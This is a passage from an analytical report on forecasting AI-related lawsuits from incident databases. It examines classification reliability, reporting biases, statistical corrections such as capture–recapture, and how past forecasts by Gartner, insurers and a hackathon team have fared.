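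931 ÷ 1,417 ≈ 0.66

The two human labelers gave identical sets of labels to only 81 entries, or 27%. GPT-5-mini agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other, scoring 0.76 and 0.81. The two labelers' kappa was a respectable 0.76, but it fell to 0.17 for one rare category.

The model's higher scores don't establish that its labels were correct. The two people saw only the responses the model had extracted, not the original article, so they couldn't catch anything it had missed or invented. Another language model checked a sample of 375 extracted statements against the articles and judged 87% of them faithful. The people and the model also had only the category names, not their definitions.

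Severity is harder to judge. Mylius's spot checks suggest that his tool's ratings differ from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Differences are more common in qualitative categories, such as harm to democratic norms, than in quantitative ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of this work, now classifies 1,600 AIID incidents, but its team has not completed a systematic validation.

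Better classifiers can't make up for facts missing from the article. In 48 of the 200 incidents in her sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had used a system designed to harm or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. The difference matters in court because a victim of a tool built to make fake nude images has a strong argument against its developer, while the maker of a general image generator can argue that the user broke its rules.

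### Several taxonomies or one stable scheme

AIID hosts several taxonomies and doesn't endorse a single one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and two independent taxonomies that analysts had applied to them. Sidhu and colleagues consider conflicting definitions a problem, because a definition can decide who has a legal duty, but they think multiple taxonomies can be useful because they help answer different questions. Moffatt's case supports this view, since an engineer would want to know why the chatbot was wrong, while a lawyer would want to know what the error cost.

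A trend is meaningful only if analysts classify incidents from the first and last years in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues note that no taxonomy had covered the whole of AIID, and that a scheme built around the technology of its day would soon put most incidents under "other". MIT's domain taxonomy grew from 23 subdomains in 2025 to 24 in 2026. When a taxonomy splits a category, the original category appears to shrink even if the incidents themselves have not changed.

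Replacing the classifier can have the same effect. Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so its classifications could change with each release. Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year and 50 involve discrimination. One version of the model finds all 50 and wrongly labels 2% of the other 950 as discrimination, for a total of 69. The next version also finds all 50 but mislabels 5% of the others, for a total of about 98. Discrimination would appear to have risen by about 40% only because the model changed, and a forecaster might predict more suits as a result.

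Analysts can keep trends comparable by reclassifying every past incident whenever the scheme or the model changes, and publishing the version used with the results. Automation makes this practical, and Mylius built his tool partly so that new taxonomies could be applied to old data. Analysts could then keep several taxonomies and still measure a trend under each. For forecasting lawsuits, the CSET harm categories are probably the best existing scheme to hold constant, because they separate financial loss from physical injury, and actual harm from potential harm. But they would still put a C$650 airline refund and an insurer's refusal to pay for a year of nursing care in the same category.

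## How reporting biases distort the trends

Even if analysts classified every incident consistently, a trend could be false because the share of harms that reach a database can change from year to year. This share is the reporting rate *r* in the earlier formula, where recorded incidents equal exposure times harm times *r*. Forecasters seldom know *r*, which depends on several separate steps.

### Six filters

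Mengesha and colleagues divide the route into a public incident database into six filters, and an incident has to pass all of them.

| Filter | What has to happen | Example of a harm that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | Software rejects an applicant, who sees only a standard email |
| Attribution | Someone connects the harm with AI | A patient blames the surgeon and never hears about the software |
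| Recording | A record exists and survives | A fraudster clones a voice for a phone call that nobody recorded |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company keeps its complaint file to itself |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper runs the story in a language no contributor reads |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | A shop scans faces accurately but without consent |

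The reporting rate, *r*, is the product of the six pass rates. If each filter passes 60% of the harms that reach it, *r* is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. If one filter's pass rate then increases to 90%, *r* rises to 7.0%. The database's count grows by half, although no more people have been harmed.

Incidents are most likely to be reported when they are sudden, new and plainly about AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give as one example a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. Their example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Its owner may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

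An incident can pass the attribution filter even if nobody has identified the company behind the AI. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton explains that when scams circulate on Facebook, news reports implicate its owner, Meta, but don't identify the tools the scammers used. More than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. These incidents add to the count of AI harms but don't identify a developer a lawyer could sue.

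Some filters matter more than others to a litigation forecast. A harm that nobody notices or connects with AI is unlikely to produce either a database entry or a lawsuit over AI, so failures at the first two filters lower both counts. Capture and scope affect only the database, because people can sue whether or not it records the harm. Changes in capture or scope are therefore the most likely to make incident counts rise or fall without a matching change in lawsuits.

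### A forecast that ranks two harms wrongly

Suppose that harms from chatbots and from insurers' software both grow by half in a year. Journalists start covering chatbots more, which triples the share of chatbot harms that reach the database. One in every 100 people harmed by either product sues. These figures are invented.

| | Chatbots, year 1 | Chatbots, year 2 | Insurance, year 1 | Insurance, year 2 |
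|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Lawsuits | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

In the first year, there is one lawsuit for every two recorded incidents, for both chatbots and insurance. A forecaster who applies that ratio to the second year's incidents will predict 45 chatbot suits and 30 insurance suits. The insurance forecast is correct, but there are only 15 chatbot suits, so the forecaster wrongly expects more chatbot suits than insurance suits.

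If media attention also tripled the share of chatbot victims who sued, there would be 45 suits, and the forecast would be correct for the wrong reason. The forecaster might then expect the number of suits to keep growing after media attention faded.

### Whether the biases cancel

Growth in recorded incidents has two parts:

recorded₂ ÷ recorded₁ = (harm₂ ÷ harm₁) × (*r*₂ ÷ *r*₁)

If the reporting rate is the same in both years, the last term is 1 and the recorded trend equals the true one. In the example, insurance incidents grow by half both in the database and in reality, although the database holds only 2% of them. Mengesha and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that stable biases cancel when analysts compare two periods, provided the way of measuring stays fixed.

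In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt that AIID's biases are stable. They write that contributors submit more incidents when the public pays more attention to AI, but journalists cover fewer AI failures as these become routine. They suspect that the growing under-reporting "heavily dominates", but they don't measure either effect. The report's lead author works for an AI insurance company. McGregor co-wrote both papers, though the insurance report states that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

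AIID's history supports Trout and colleagues' point about instability. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise. By the formula above, harm grew only if the reporting rate rose by less than 55%. Atherton told Booth that the growth in incidents is partly due to closer media scrutiny.

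Search effort has also changed. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton described concentrated searches of Balkan and other south-eastern European news for incidents that the database had missed. A few people can have a large effect on the count this way. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of submitters have each sent hundreds of reports, while most have sent only one. The top submitters are current or former editors, and the trend could change if one of them left or learned another language.

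The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the media reports in the AIM database into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined.

If every theme had a stable reporting rate, these movements would reflect changes in harm alone. Harm from cyberattacks could change this way, since attacks can come in waves, but this is less likely for privacy, where the use of data tends to build up steadily. The study measures only coverage, so it can't separate changes in harm from changes in reporting. Its shares are also a poor guide to counts. If a theme has 20 of 100 entries one year and 24 of 200 the next, its share falls from 20% to 12% while its count rises by a fifth.

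Discrimination shows this instability more clearly. Booth reports that AIID's discrimination incidents fell in 2025, according to a language-model classification that its makers have not fully validated. That May, Judge Lin allowed the age-discrimination collective in *Mobley v. Workday* to go ahead, and more than 15,000 people later joined. A forecaster who followed the incident trend would have expected less hiring litigation just as the largest group of claimants was forming.

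The OECD tries to correct for general interest in AI by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. In a January 2026 presentation, it said that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI events was stable. On its page for the monitor, the OECD now says that the share has fallen. Dividing removes growth in attention that affects all AI news equally, but it can't correct for journalists moving from one harm to another. A boom in stories about AI investment would also lower the share even if harm were constant.

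Mengesha and colleagues are right that stable biases cancel, but AIID's biases aren't stable. The problem is worst when a forecaster compares types of harm, because attention can rise for one and fall for another in the same year. Trout and colleagues' view that under-reporting dominates is still a guess, and the 55% rise is compatible with bias in either direction.

### Incidents against usage

Trout and colleagues also tried to measure whether advanced general-purpose AI causes more or less trouble per unit of use. They compared an index of incidents with an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines four series: AIID entries involving generative or other frontier AI, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits from George Washington University's tracker. The usage index combines users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text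 models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which is given double weight.

| Measure | 2025 level (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 |
| AIID incidents (one of its series) | about 2.2 |
| Lawsuits (one of its series) | about 3 |
| Usage index | 19.26 |
| Companies' spending on models (one of its series) | about 25 |

Dividing 3.77 by 19.26 gives about 0.20, so incidents per unit of usage fell by roughly 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation after removing one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. Without AIID, the series in which they suspect under-reporting is growing, the ratio still fell by 69%.

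One of their published checks doesn't match the method they describe. They report that the incident index rises from 3.77 to 5.94 without AIID, but removing one series from a plain average of four could raise it to at most 5.03. Some company series have no data for 2023, so those series probably enter the index in another way. This doesn't affect the direction of the result, but it makes the exact figures less reliable.

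Under-reporting would have to be severe to explain the whole decline. If incidents had kept pace with the usage index, AIID would have captured only about a ninth as large a share of them in 2025 as in 2023 (2.2 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.11). A drop that large is conceivable, since chatbot use has grown much faster than the number of journalists who write about chatbots.

For forecasting litigation, the individual series are more useful than the index. Lawsuits tripled while AIID's incidents roughly doubled, so suits per recorded incident rose by about 40%. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that this ratio would stay constant would have predicted too few suits for 2025. Scaling suits with usage would have been worse, predicting more than six times as many as were filed.

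The incident index can't be used to predict lawsuits because lawsuits make up a quarter of it, so a wave of filings raises the index even if no other series moves. Company disclosures include banned accounts and removed posts, many of which are harms prevented. They also depend on how hard a company looks for violations. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, almost as fast as messages to ChatGPT, which grew 5.8-fold. Better detection could account for much of the growth in actions and reports.

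The index also leaves out severity. Trout and colleagues believe that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, and contrast a chatbot's false refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death suits in 2025. Incidents per use could therefore fall by 80% while the money at stake in court rose. The index doesn't cover older kinds of AI either, because the lawsuit filter removes cases about autonomous vehicles, face recognition and hiring software unless they involve a generative model. It also has only three yearly values, too few to show whether the decline was steady.

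### When lawsuits discourage reports

Litigation can lower the reporting rate. The people best placed to describe an AI failure work for the company responsible, and McGregor warned that plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain whatever they write down. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google made that risk more concrete for companies with similar products.

Suppose a company's product harms 1,000 people in a year and the company discloses 10% of the cases, which gives 100 reports. The next year it loses a trial, and its lawyers then approve disclosure of only 5% of cases. The product harms 1,500 people that year, but the company publishes only 75 reports. A forecaster relying on the public record would predict a decline in lawsuits, even though more people have been harmed and more are ready to sue.

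McGregor notes that many companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the label "incident". He recommends that in-house lawyers turn what the company learns into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase its liability. That might well make products safer, but outsiders would learn even less about what went wrong.

A wave of lawsuits could lower the number of reports in a voluntary database but raise it where the law requires reporting, as happened when lawsuits over the Essure implant prompted more reports.

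McGregor's argument rests on incentives and on his conversations with companies and governments. Nobody has measured how much disclosure falls after a verdict. The closest evidence comes from Richards and colleagues, who found that formal company responses were scarce in AIID. Companies gave few or no responses to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system. Fear of lawsuits would explain this, but so would a wish to avoid bad publicity. The data also end in March 2025, a year before the verdict.

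### Fabricated citations, where little goes unrecorded

Lawyers and litigants who file AI-written documents sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. These errors are far more likely than most AI harms to be noticed, traced to AI and publicly reported. The opposing side has a motive to check every citation, an invented case is strong evidence that someone used a chatbot, and a judge who discovers one often writes about it in a public decision.

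Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of such decisions. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that it covers cases in which generative AI produced false content, usually citations, and not the wider set of all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. The list has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases listed | Added per month since previous row (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
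| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 90 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 | 150 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 150 |

The two figures for 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest comes from the company Vaquill, which counts 1,492 of the cases as American. eDiscovery Today doubts that better searching explains the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable argument about Charlotin's searching, but it doesn't show whether judges and opposing lawyers have become better at noticing fake citations. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, no decision mentions it, and a later search can't find it.

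The list has more than four times as many cases as the 468 disputes that J.S. Held was tracking at the end of September. Few of the cases on the list are new lawsuits over AI, because fabricated citations usually appear in disputes about something else. A forecast based on the count alone would therefore wrongly rank them as the largest source of AI litigation. AI on Trial, the set of 500 cases that Isadora Valadares Assunção described in her article for the Press Council of South Africa, also includes cases of this kind. Its largest category, the legal profession, grew from three cases in 2021 to 32 in 2024 and includes a case in which judges cited ChatGPT in their own opinions.

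The sums are also small. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. If all 2,184 cases had cost $10,000 each, the total would be about $22 million, or 1.5% of Anthropic's settlement with authors.

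Clients could sue lawyers whose invented citations lost them a case, and those malpractice claims could be worth much more. There will probably be few of them relative to the number of cases on the list, because most of the cases involve people who represented themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and so have no lawyer to sue.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

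Statisticians have several ways to correct an incomplete count. The best known is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark *n*₁ fish, release them, and later catch *n*₂ more, of which *m* carry a mark. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it should match the marked share of the lake, so *m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*. Rearranging gives the total number of fish:

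*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Two incident databases can serve as the two catches. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen, and AIID records 100 and AIM records 300. If being in one database doesn't affect an incident's chance of being in the other, AIM should include 30% of AIID's incidents, which is 30. The formula then gives 100 × 300 ÷ 30 = 1,000, the correct total.

AIID and AIM are not independent, because both rely mainly on news reports. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AIM works from a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and Mengesha and colleagues think it probably overlaps substantially with AIID's sources. Suppose journalists write about only 400 of the 1,000 incidents. To reach the same totals, AIID must record a quarter of those 400 and AIM three quarters, so they share about 75 incidents instead of 30.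 The estimate becomes:

100 × 300 ÷ 75 = 400

The formula counts only the incidents that reached the press and misses the other 600. A third news-based database would miss the same 600.

Two other features of the databases push the estimate up. AIM can list one incident several times. If its 300 incidents filled 450 entries and an analyst matched each AIID incident to just one of them, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600. Atherton's searches for incidents that earlier coverage had missed reduce the overlap between the databases, which also raises the estimate. These errors could offset the effect of the shared reliance on news and produce a plausible total by accident.

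With the actual spring 2026 totals of 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in AIM, the estimate of *N* depends almost entirely on how many incidents the databases share. It would be about 13,500 if they shared 1,000 incidents and about 26,900 if they shared 500. Neither estimate would include harms that never became news.

An analyst who can't estimate the missing cases can still work out the limits of what they might contain. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend this approach, which the economist Charles Manski developed, because AIID favours highly visible events. A simple version concerns shares. Let *s* be the share of recorded incidents that involve discrimination and *ρ* the fraction of all incidents that go unrecorded. At one extreme none of the unrecorded incidents involve discrimination, and at the other all of them do,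 so the true share lies between:

(1 − *ρ*) × *s* and (1 − *ρ*) × *s* + *ρ*

Discrimination makes up about 15% of the AIID incidents that Yu and Hutson compared with court opinions. If half of all incidents went unrecorded, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 57.5%. If nine in ten went unrecorded, the range would be 1.5% to 91.5%, too wide to help a forecaster. Narrowing it requires outside information, such as a survey of how many rejected applicants suspect discrimination. Without that, it may be more honest to make no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues made none for trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, where attackers conceal what they do and nobody reports failed attempts.

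Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is:

E = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

Lee and colleagues found that AI medical devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Recalls are rare enough to treat this odds ratio as a risk ratio, which gives an E-value of about 5.0. To explain the whole link, an unmeasured factor, such as the number of units sold, would have to make both missing validation and recalls about five times as likely. The E-value addresses confounding, but it doesn't correct for faults that nobody reported.

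Late entries are easier to correct, because the database eventually receives them. Let *F*(*d*) be the share of incidents that editors have added within *d* months of the event, out of all those they will ever add. An analyst can estimate it from earlier years and divide:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far ÷ *F*(*d*)

Suppose a database lists 76 incidents from a quarter two years ago and 48 from the latest quarter, an apparent fall of 37%. If editors usually add 95% of incidents within two years but only 40% within three months, the estimated totals are 76 ÷ 0.95 = 80 and 48 ÷ 0.40 = 120, a rise of 50%.

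This correction assumes that editors' speed has not changed. If AIID's contributors now use alerts and find 60% of incidents within three months, the second estimate is also 80, and there was no rise. Searches through old news make *F* harder to estimate because they add incidents from years that had seemed complete. For example, the 2021 arrest of Kimberlee Williams entered AIID five years late. Analysts can recalculate *F* from AIID's submission dates, but they will detect a change in editors' speed only after it has affected the latest figures.

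## Forecasts made so far, and how they have fared

Late entries also affected the only public statistical forecast built on AIID. A team made it in November 2025 at a hackathon hosted by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and published a plainer account in January 2026. The forecast covers how many incidents AIID will record each year to 2030 and how they will divide among the seven domains of MIT's taxonomy. It doesn't cover lawsuits. Most lawsuit forecasts come from companies that sell advice or insurance, which explain far less about their methods.

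### How the incident model works

The model first forecasts the yearly total. It uses Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as random around a mean, λ, and lets the logarithm of that mean follow a trend:

log λ(*t*) = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂ × max(0, *t* − 2021) + *s*(*t*)

Here *t* is the year, β₂ is the extra growth after 2021, when the counts began to climb faster, and *s*(*t*) is a smooth curve that can bend only slightly. Because the model describes the logarithm of the expected count, each year after 2021 multiplies that count by roughly the same factor, e^(β₁ + β₂). The team gave recent years more weight and adjusted the results to prevent implausible dips.

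Multinomial logistic regression then divides the total among the domains. Each domain *k* has a score, η, that changes smoothly over time, and its share is:

*p*ₖ(*t*) = exp(ηₖ(*t*)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ(*t*))

The shares always add up to 1. The forecast gave extra weight to domains whose share had recently surged. For later years, it blended the shares with their historical average and with an equal split.

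The last step estimates uncertainty. In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so a forecast of 438 incidents would have a 90% range of only about 404 to 472. Real counts vary more, since one election or one editor's search can add dozens of entries. The team therefore repeated the forecast many times in Monte Carlo simulations, randomly varying the fitted trend and the shares and drawing growth from a negative binomial distribution, whose variance exceeds its mean. The prediction interval is the middle 90% of the results.

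Because 2025 had not ended, the team scaled up that year's count so far. If AIID held 250 incidents by the end of October, and 83% of a year's incidents usually happen by then, the estimate would be 250 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 301. This adjusts for the remaining months but not for earlier incidents that editors had yet to add. The team acknowledged that this omission would make its 2025 figure too low.

### Backtests on three years

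To test the model, the team forecast 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only data from earlier years, and compared the results with a naive baseline. The baseline was the average of the previous three years, scaled by average recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
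| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's forecast was too low every year, and the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024, when the baseline was easy to beat because a three-year average lags behind a count that grows by half annually. Assuming that 2023's growth would repeat would have given a 2024 forecast of 149 × (149 ÷ 98) ≈ 227, an error of 12 compared with the model's 11.

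The same simple rule gives 310 incidents for 2025. The model's median was 302, although it used data from most of the year. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) puts AIID's total for 2025 at 362. The model's median is lower partly because the team's series has 215 incidents for 2024, while AIID's published total is 233. Scaling the median up by the same proportion gives 327, still 35 short.

The team reported that its 90% intervals contained the true count in all three test years. But it had tuned the width of the intervals on those same years, and with a slightly smaller setting the 2023 interval missed the true count. The intervals it chose were on average 1.68 times as wide as the count. The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, which is only 0.66 times as wide as its median of 1,902. It is proportionally less than half as wide as the test intervals, although a forecast five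 years ahead should be less certain than one for next year.

### Six to eleven times by 2030

The main forecast is that recorded incidents could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. Those multiples are based on a count of 215, which the paper's text gives for 2025 but its table gives for 2024. The table's count for 2025 is 302. The same forecast interval is a rise of about 4 to 8 times from 302, or 3.5 to 7 times from the 362 incidents that AIID actually recorded.

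Underneath the machinery, the median is almost exactly constant growth:

302 × 1.445⁵ ≈ 1,902

The interval allows average growth of between 33% and 53% a year for five years. AIID's count grew by 55% in 2025, and growth could easily fall below 33% if journalists lose interest. The team acknowledged most of these limitations, writing that its forecasts cover recorded incidents and not all harm, that the model assumes endless growth, and that one person had compiled half the reports in the database. If that person stopped, the forecast could fail even though harm continued to grow.

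The forecast by domain matters more for litigation, but its ranking is misleading. Malicious use comes first in 2030 with 691 incidents, followed by misinformation with 419. Many of the malicious cases are scams by people whom nobody can identify or sue. Copyright disputes would most naturally fall in the domain that includes the devaluation of creative work, which has 82 incidents, or 4% of the total. The team also lists failures of AI systems among the three fastest-growing domains, but in its table they grow fivefold from 2025, while human–computer interaction, which includes unhealthy reliance on chatbots, grows more than sixfold.

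The model's median for malicious use falls from 39% of incidents in 2024 to 25% in 2025. Early evidence on these shares comes from MIT's classification of AIID, which shows the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Both could be right, because fraud is only part of the malicious domain, but the share of other malicious uses would have to fall steeply.

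### The forecast for 2026 so far

The model's median for 2026 is 438. Atherton's quarterly roundups and the AI Incident Database's front page give the entry numbers needed for a first check:

| Period | New entry numbers | Per month (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
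| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

Judging by the numbers Atherton lists up to January, about 36 of them belong to that month, so editors created roughly 500 entries between New Year and mid-November. That already exceeds 438, but the model forecasts incidents by the date they happened, and many of the new entries are for events in earlier years. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July, 72 happened in 2026, 37 in 2025 and 10 earlier, while three have no date.

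If those proportions hold for the whole year, AIID had about 300 incidents from 2026 by mid-November and will have about 340 by the end of December. Editors would also have added about 175 incidents from 2025 during 2026. If they add as many from 2026 during 2027, the eventual total will be around 515. This estimate is rough because one quarter's proportions may not apply to the other quarters, and Atherton's searches can change them. But the model's forecast of 438 is probably about 15% too low, and its forecasts were also too low in all the earlier tests.

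### Gartner's "death by AI" claims

The most specific prediction about lawsuits came from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025), in a list of ten predictions for business leaders. It predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would pass 2,000 by the end of 2026 because of weak guardrails.

Gartner seems to have doubled the number after the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported 1,000 worldwide on the day, and Gartner (2025) gave the same number in its Australian release a day later. By July 2026 the American release gave 2,000 but still carried its original date, 21 October 2025. Gartner (2026) had also given 2,000 in April. One other prediction differs between the releases. The Australian release gives programmable payments as 22% of transactions, and the American one gives 20%. Gartner probably revised the American page without marking the change. Saving a copy of such a prediction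 when it appears would make it possible to score the original version later.

With less than a month left, known filings fall far short of either number. J.S. Held's monitor had 468 AI disputes of every kind at the end of September, which would be less than half of 1,000 even if all of them concerned deaths. The known suits over deaths linked to chatbots and driver assistance number in the dozens. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints against OpenAI for 13 and 14 October 2026, but at most four could be wrongful-death suits, because the others came from states or concerned children's data.

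If "claim" has its ordinary meaning of a lawsuit, Gartner's prediction has almost certainly failed. Gartner could still argue that it was right, because it didn't define a legal claim. The term might include demand letters, insurance claims, arbitration, or every fatal crash in which a car had some automated function, and nobody keeps a worldwide count of any of these. The prediction also covers only claims "due to insufficient AI risk guardrails", and a company can settle a death claim without anyone establishing the cause.

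Gartner sells research and advice on managing this kind of risk. In the headline of its April release, it urged companies' lawyers to assess AI insurance, and it put the 2,000 figure directly below. Gartner published no method, starting count or probability for its predictions, so readers can't tell whether 2,000 was an estimate or a way to get attention.

### What two insurers expect

Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) came out six days before Gartner's list. Armilla sells AI liability insurance and recommends that companies buy it. Armilla bases its expectations for "2026 and beyond" on a private database of 189 American cases and enforcement actions since 2012, although the paper also describes an analysis of 200 cases from that database.

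Armilla's database seems to miss many suits. It lists 14 new filings for 2025 up to mid-October, while Cornerstone's figures imply about 16 AI-related investor class actions alone that year. Armilla may add cases late, as the AI Incident Database does.

The most useful of the four expectations is about where risk will concentrate. Armilla names three conditions: many interactions with consumers or patients, a law that provides statutory damages or bars discrimination, and decisions that affect thousands of people at once. These conditions fit the litigation under Illinois's biometric law and *Mobley v. Workday*, and they explain litigation better than any count of incidents. But Armilla had seen both examples before it wrote the paper, so they can't count as successful predictions. It expected financial services, health care, employment technology and consumer platforms to be most exposed.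 The states' suits against OpenAI in 2026 fit its expectation for consumer platforms. In health care and employment, developments so far have mostly been further steps in cases that began in 2023.

Armilla also expects clearer rules on liability to bring more lawsuits. The record suggests that whether the rules favor plaintiffs or defendants matters more than how clear they are. The 2019 court ruling on Illinois's biometric law brought more suits, but the 2024 amendment, which was equally clear, discouraged them. Copyright owners have sued in growing numbers even though the law on fair use has stayed unclear.

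The other two expectations are too loose to check because Armilla gives no figure for either. It says that suits over specific AI systems will have higher stakes, and that cases about false or misleading output, then 5% of its database, will grow "significantly" in the near future. One trend behind these expectations, courts' growing willingness to certify large groups of plaintiffs, faces a test at the Workday hearing in March 2027.

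Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re, has combined AIID with a litigation database to chart a rising number of AI incidents. It divides them into first-party incidents, in which a company damages its own business, and third-party incidents, in which it harms someone else. The division is useful to insurers because only third-party incidents can lead to liability claims. A harm that is in both sources, such as Mobley's, would count twice in the total unless someone matched the lists. The chart shows past incidents, but the rise suggests that other insurers will need more of the cover Swiss Re sells them.

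### Insurers' exclusions as a forecast

Insurers also forecast through the policies they sell. If an insurer charges a company $20,000 a year for AI liability cover, expects to pay out 60% of its premiums and thinks an average claim would cost $1 million, its price implies an annual chance of a claim of:

$20,000 × 0.6 ÷ $1,000,000 = 1.2%

An insurer that misjudges AI claims loses money, so its prices are harder to dismiss than a press release. But few such prices are public. Trout and colleagues write that most AI risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous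 agents. Silent coverage therefore probably reflects inattention more than a judgment that claims will be rare.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader one that applies to companies' liability for any use of AI. These exclusions are not clear predictions of a wave of lawsuits, because they contain no numbers and an insurer can have a reason to refuse cover even if it expects few suits.

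Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects ten a year, and a year with more than 20 would be very rare. Now suppose a second insurer sells the same number of policies, but all its customers use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault in that model that leads every customer to make a $1 million claim. Both insurers expect to pay $10 million a year on average, but one year in a hundred would cost the second insurer $1 billion, so it might have to stop selling cover.

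That second case resembles the current market. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of companies' AI deployments depend on three model providers. They want insurers to cover AI explicitly, and the lead author's employer sells such cover, but they still recommend excluding losses from failures at those providers for now. They also doubt that insurers can use past claims to set prices, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

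Insurers' earlier exclusions have been poor predictors of litigation. American insurers added exclusions for asbestos in the mid-1980s, after thousands of workers had already sued. In the late 1990s they added exclusions for the millennium bug, and few suits followed.

### How insurers forecast other mass lawsuits

Insurers have more experience with chemicals and drugs. Praedicat, founded in 2012 with roots in the RAND Corporation and later bought by Moody's, built software that analyzes peer-reviewed studies. It estimates how strongly the research supports a causal link between a given substance and a given injury, and how that evidence is likely to develop. It combines these estimates with data on which industries use the substance, so an insurer can see which customers might face suits. Praedicat sells the results, and there appears to be no public comparison of its past rankings with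 the lawsuits that followed.

Past mass lawsuits give some idea of how well the approach could work. Researchers had linked asbestos with lung cancer and mesothelioma by 1960, and mass litigation grew after a 1973 appeal ruling. For talc and ovarian cancer, the first study of patients came in 1982, more than 30 years before the wave of suits. Such gaps give an insurer time to act, but they vary too much to predict when a wave of suits will come.

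Waves of lawsuits can also form without scientific support, and a model that required scientific consensus would have missed those over silicone breast implants and the weedkiller glyphosate. Women with the implants sued in such numbers that manufacturers agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion in 1994. Five years later the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that the implants caused the systemic diseases at the centre of many claims. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. American regulators disagreed, but lawsuits followed within months.

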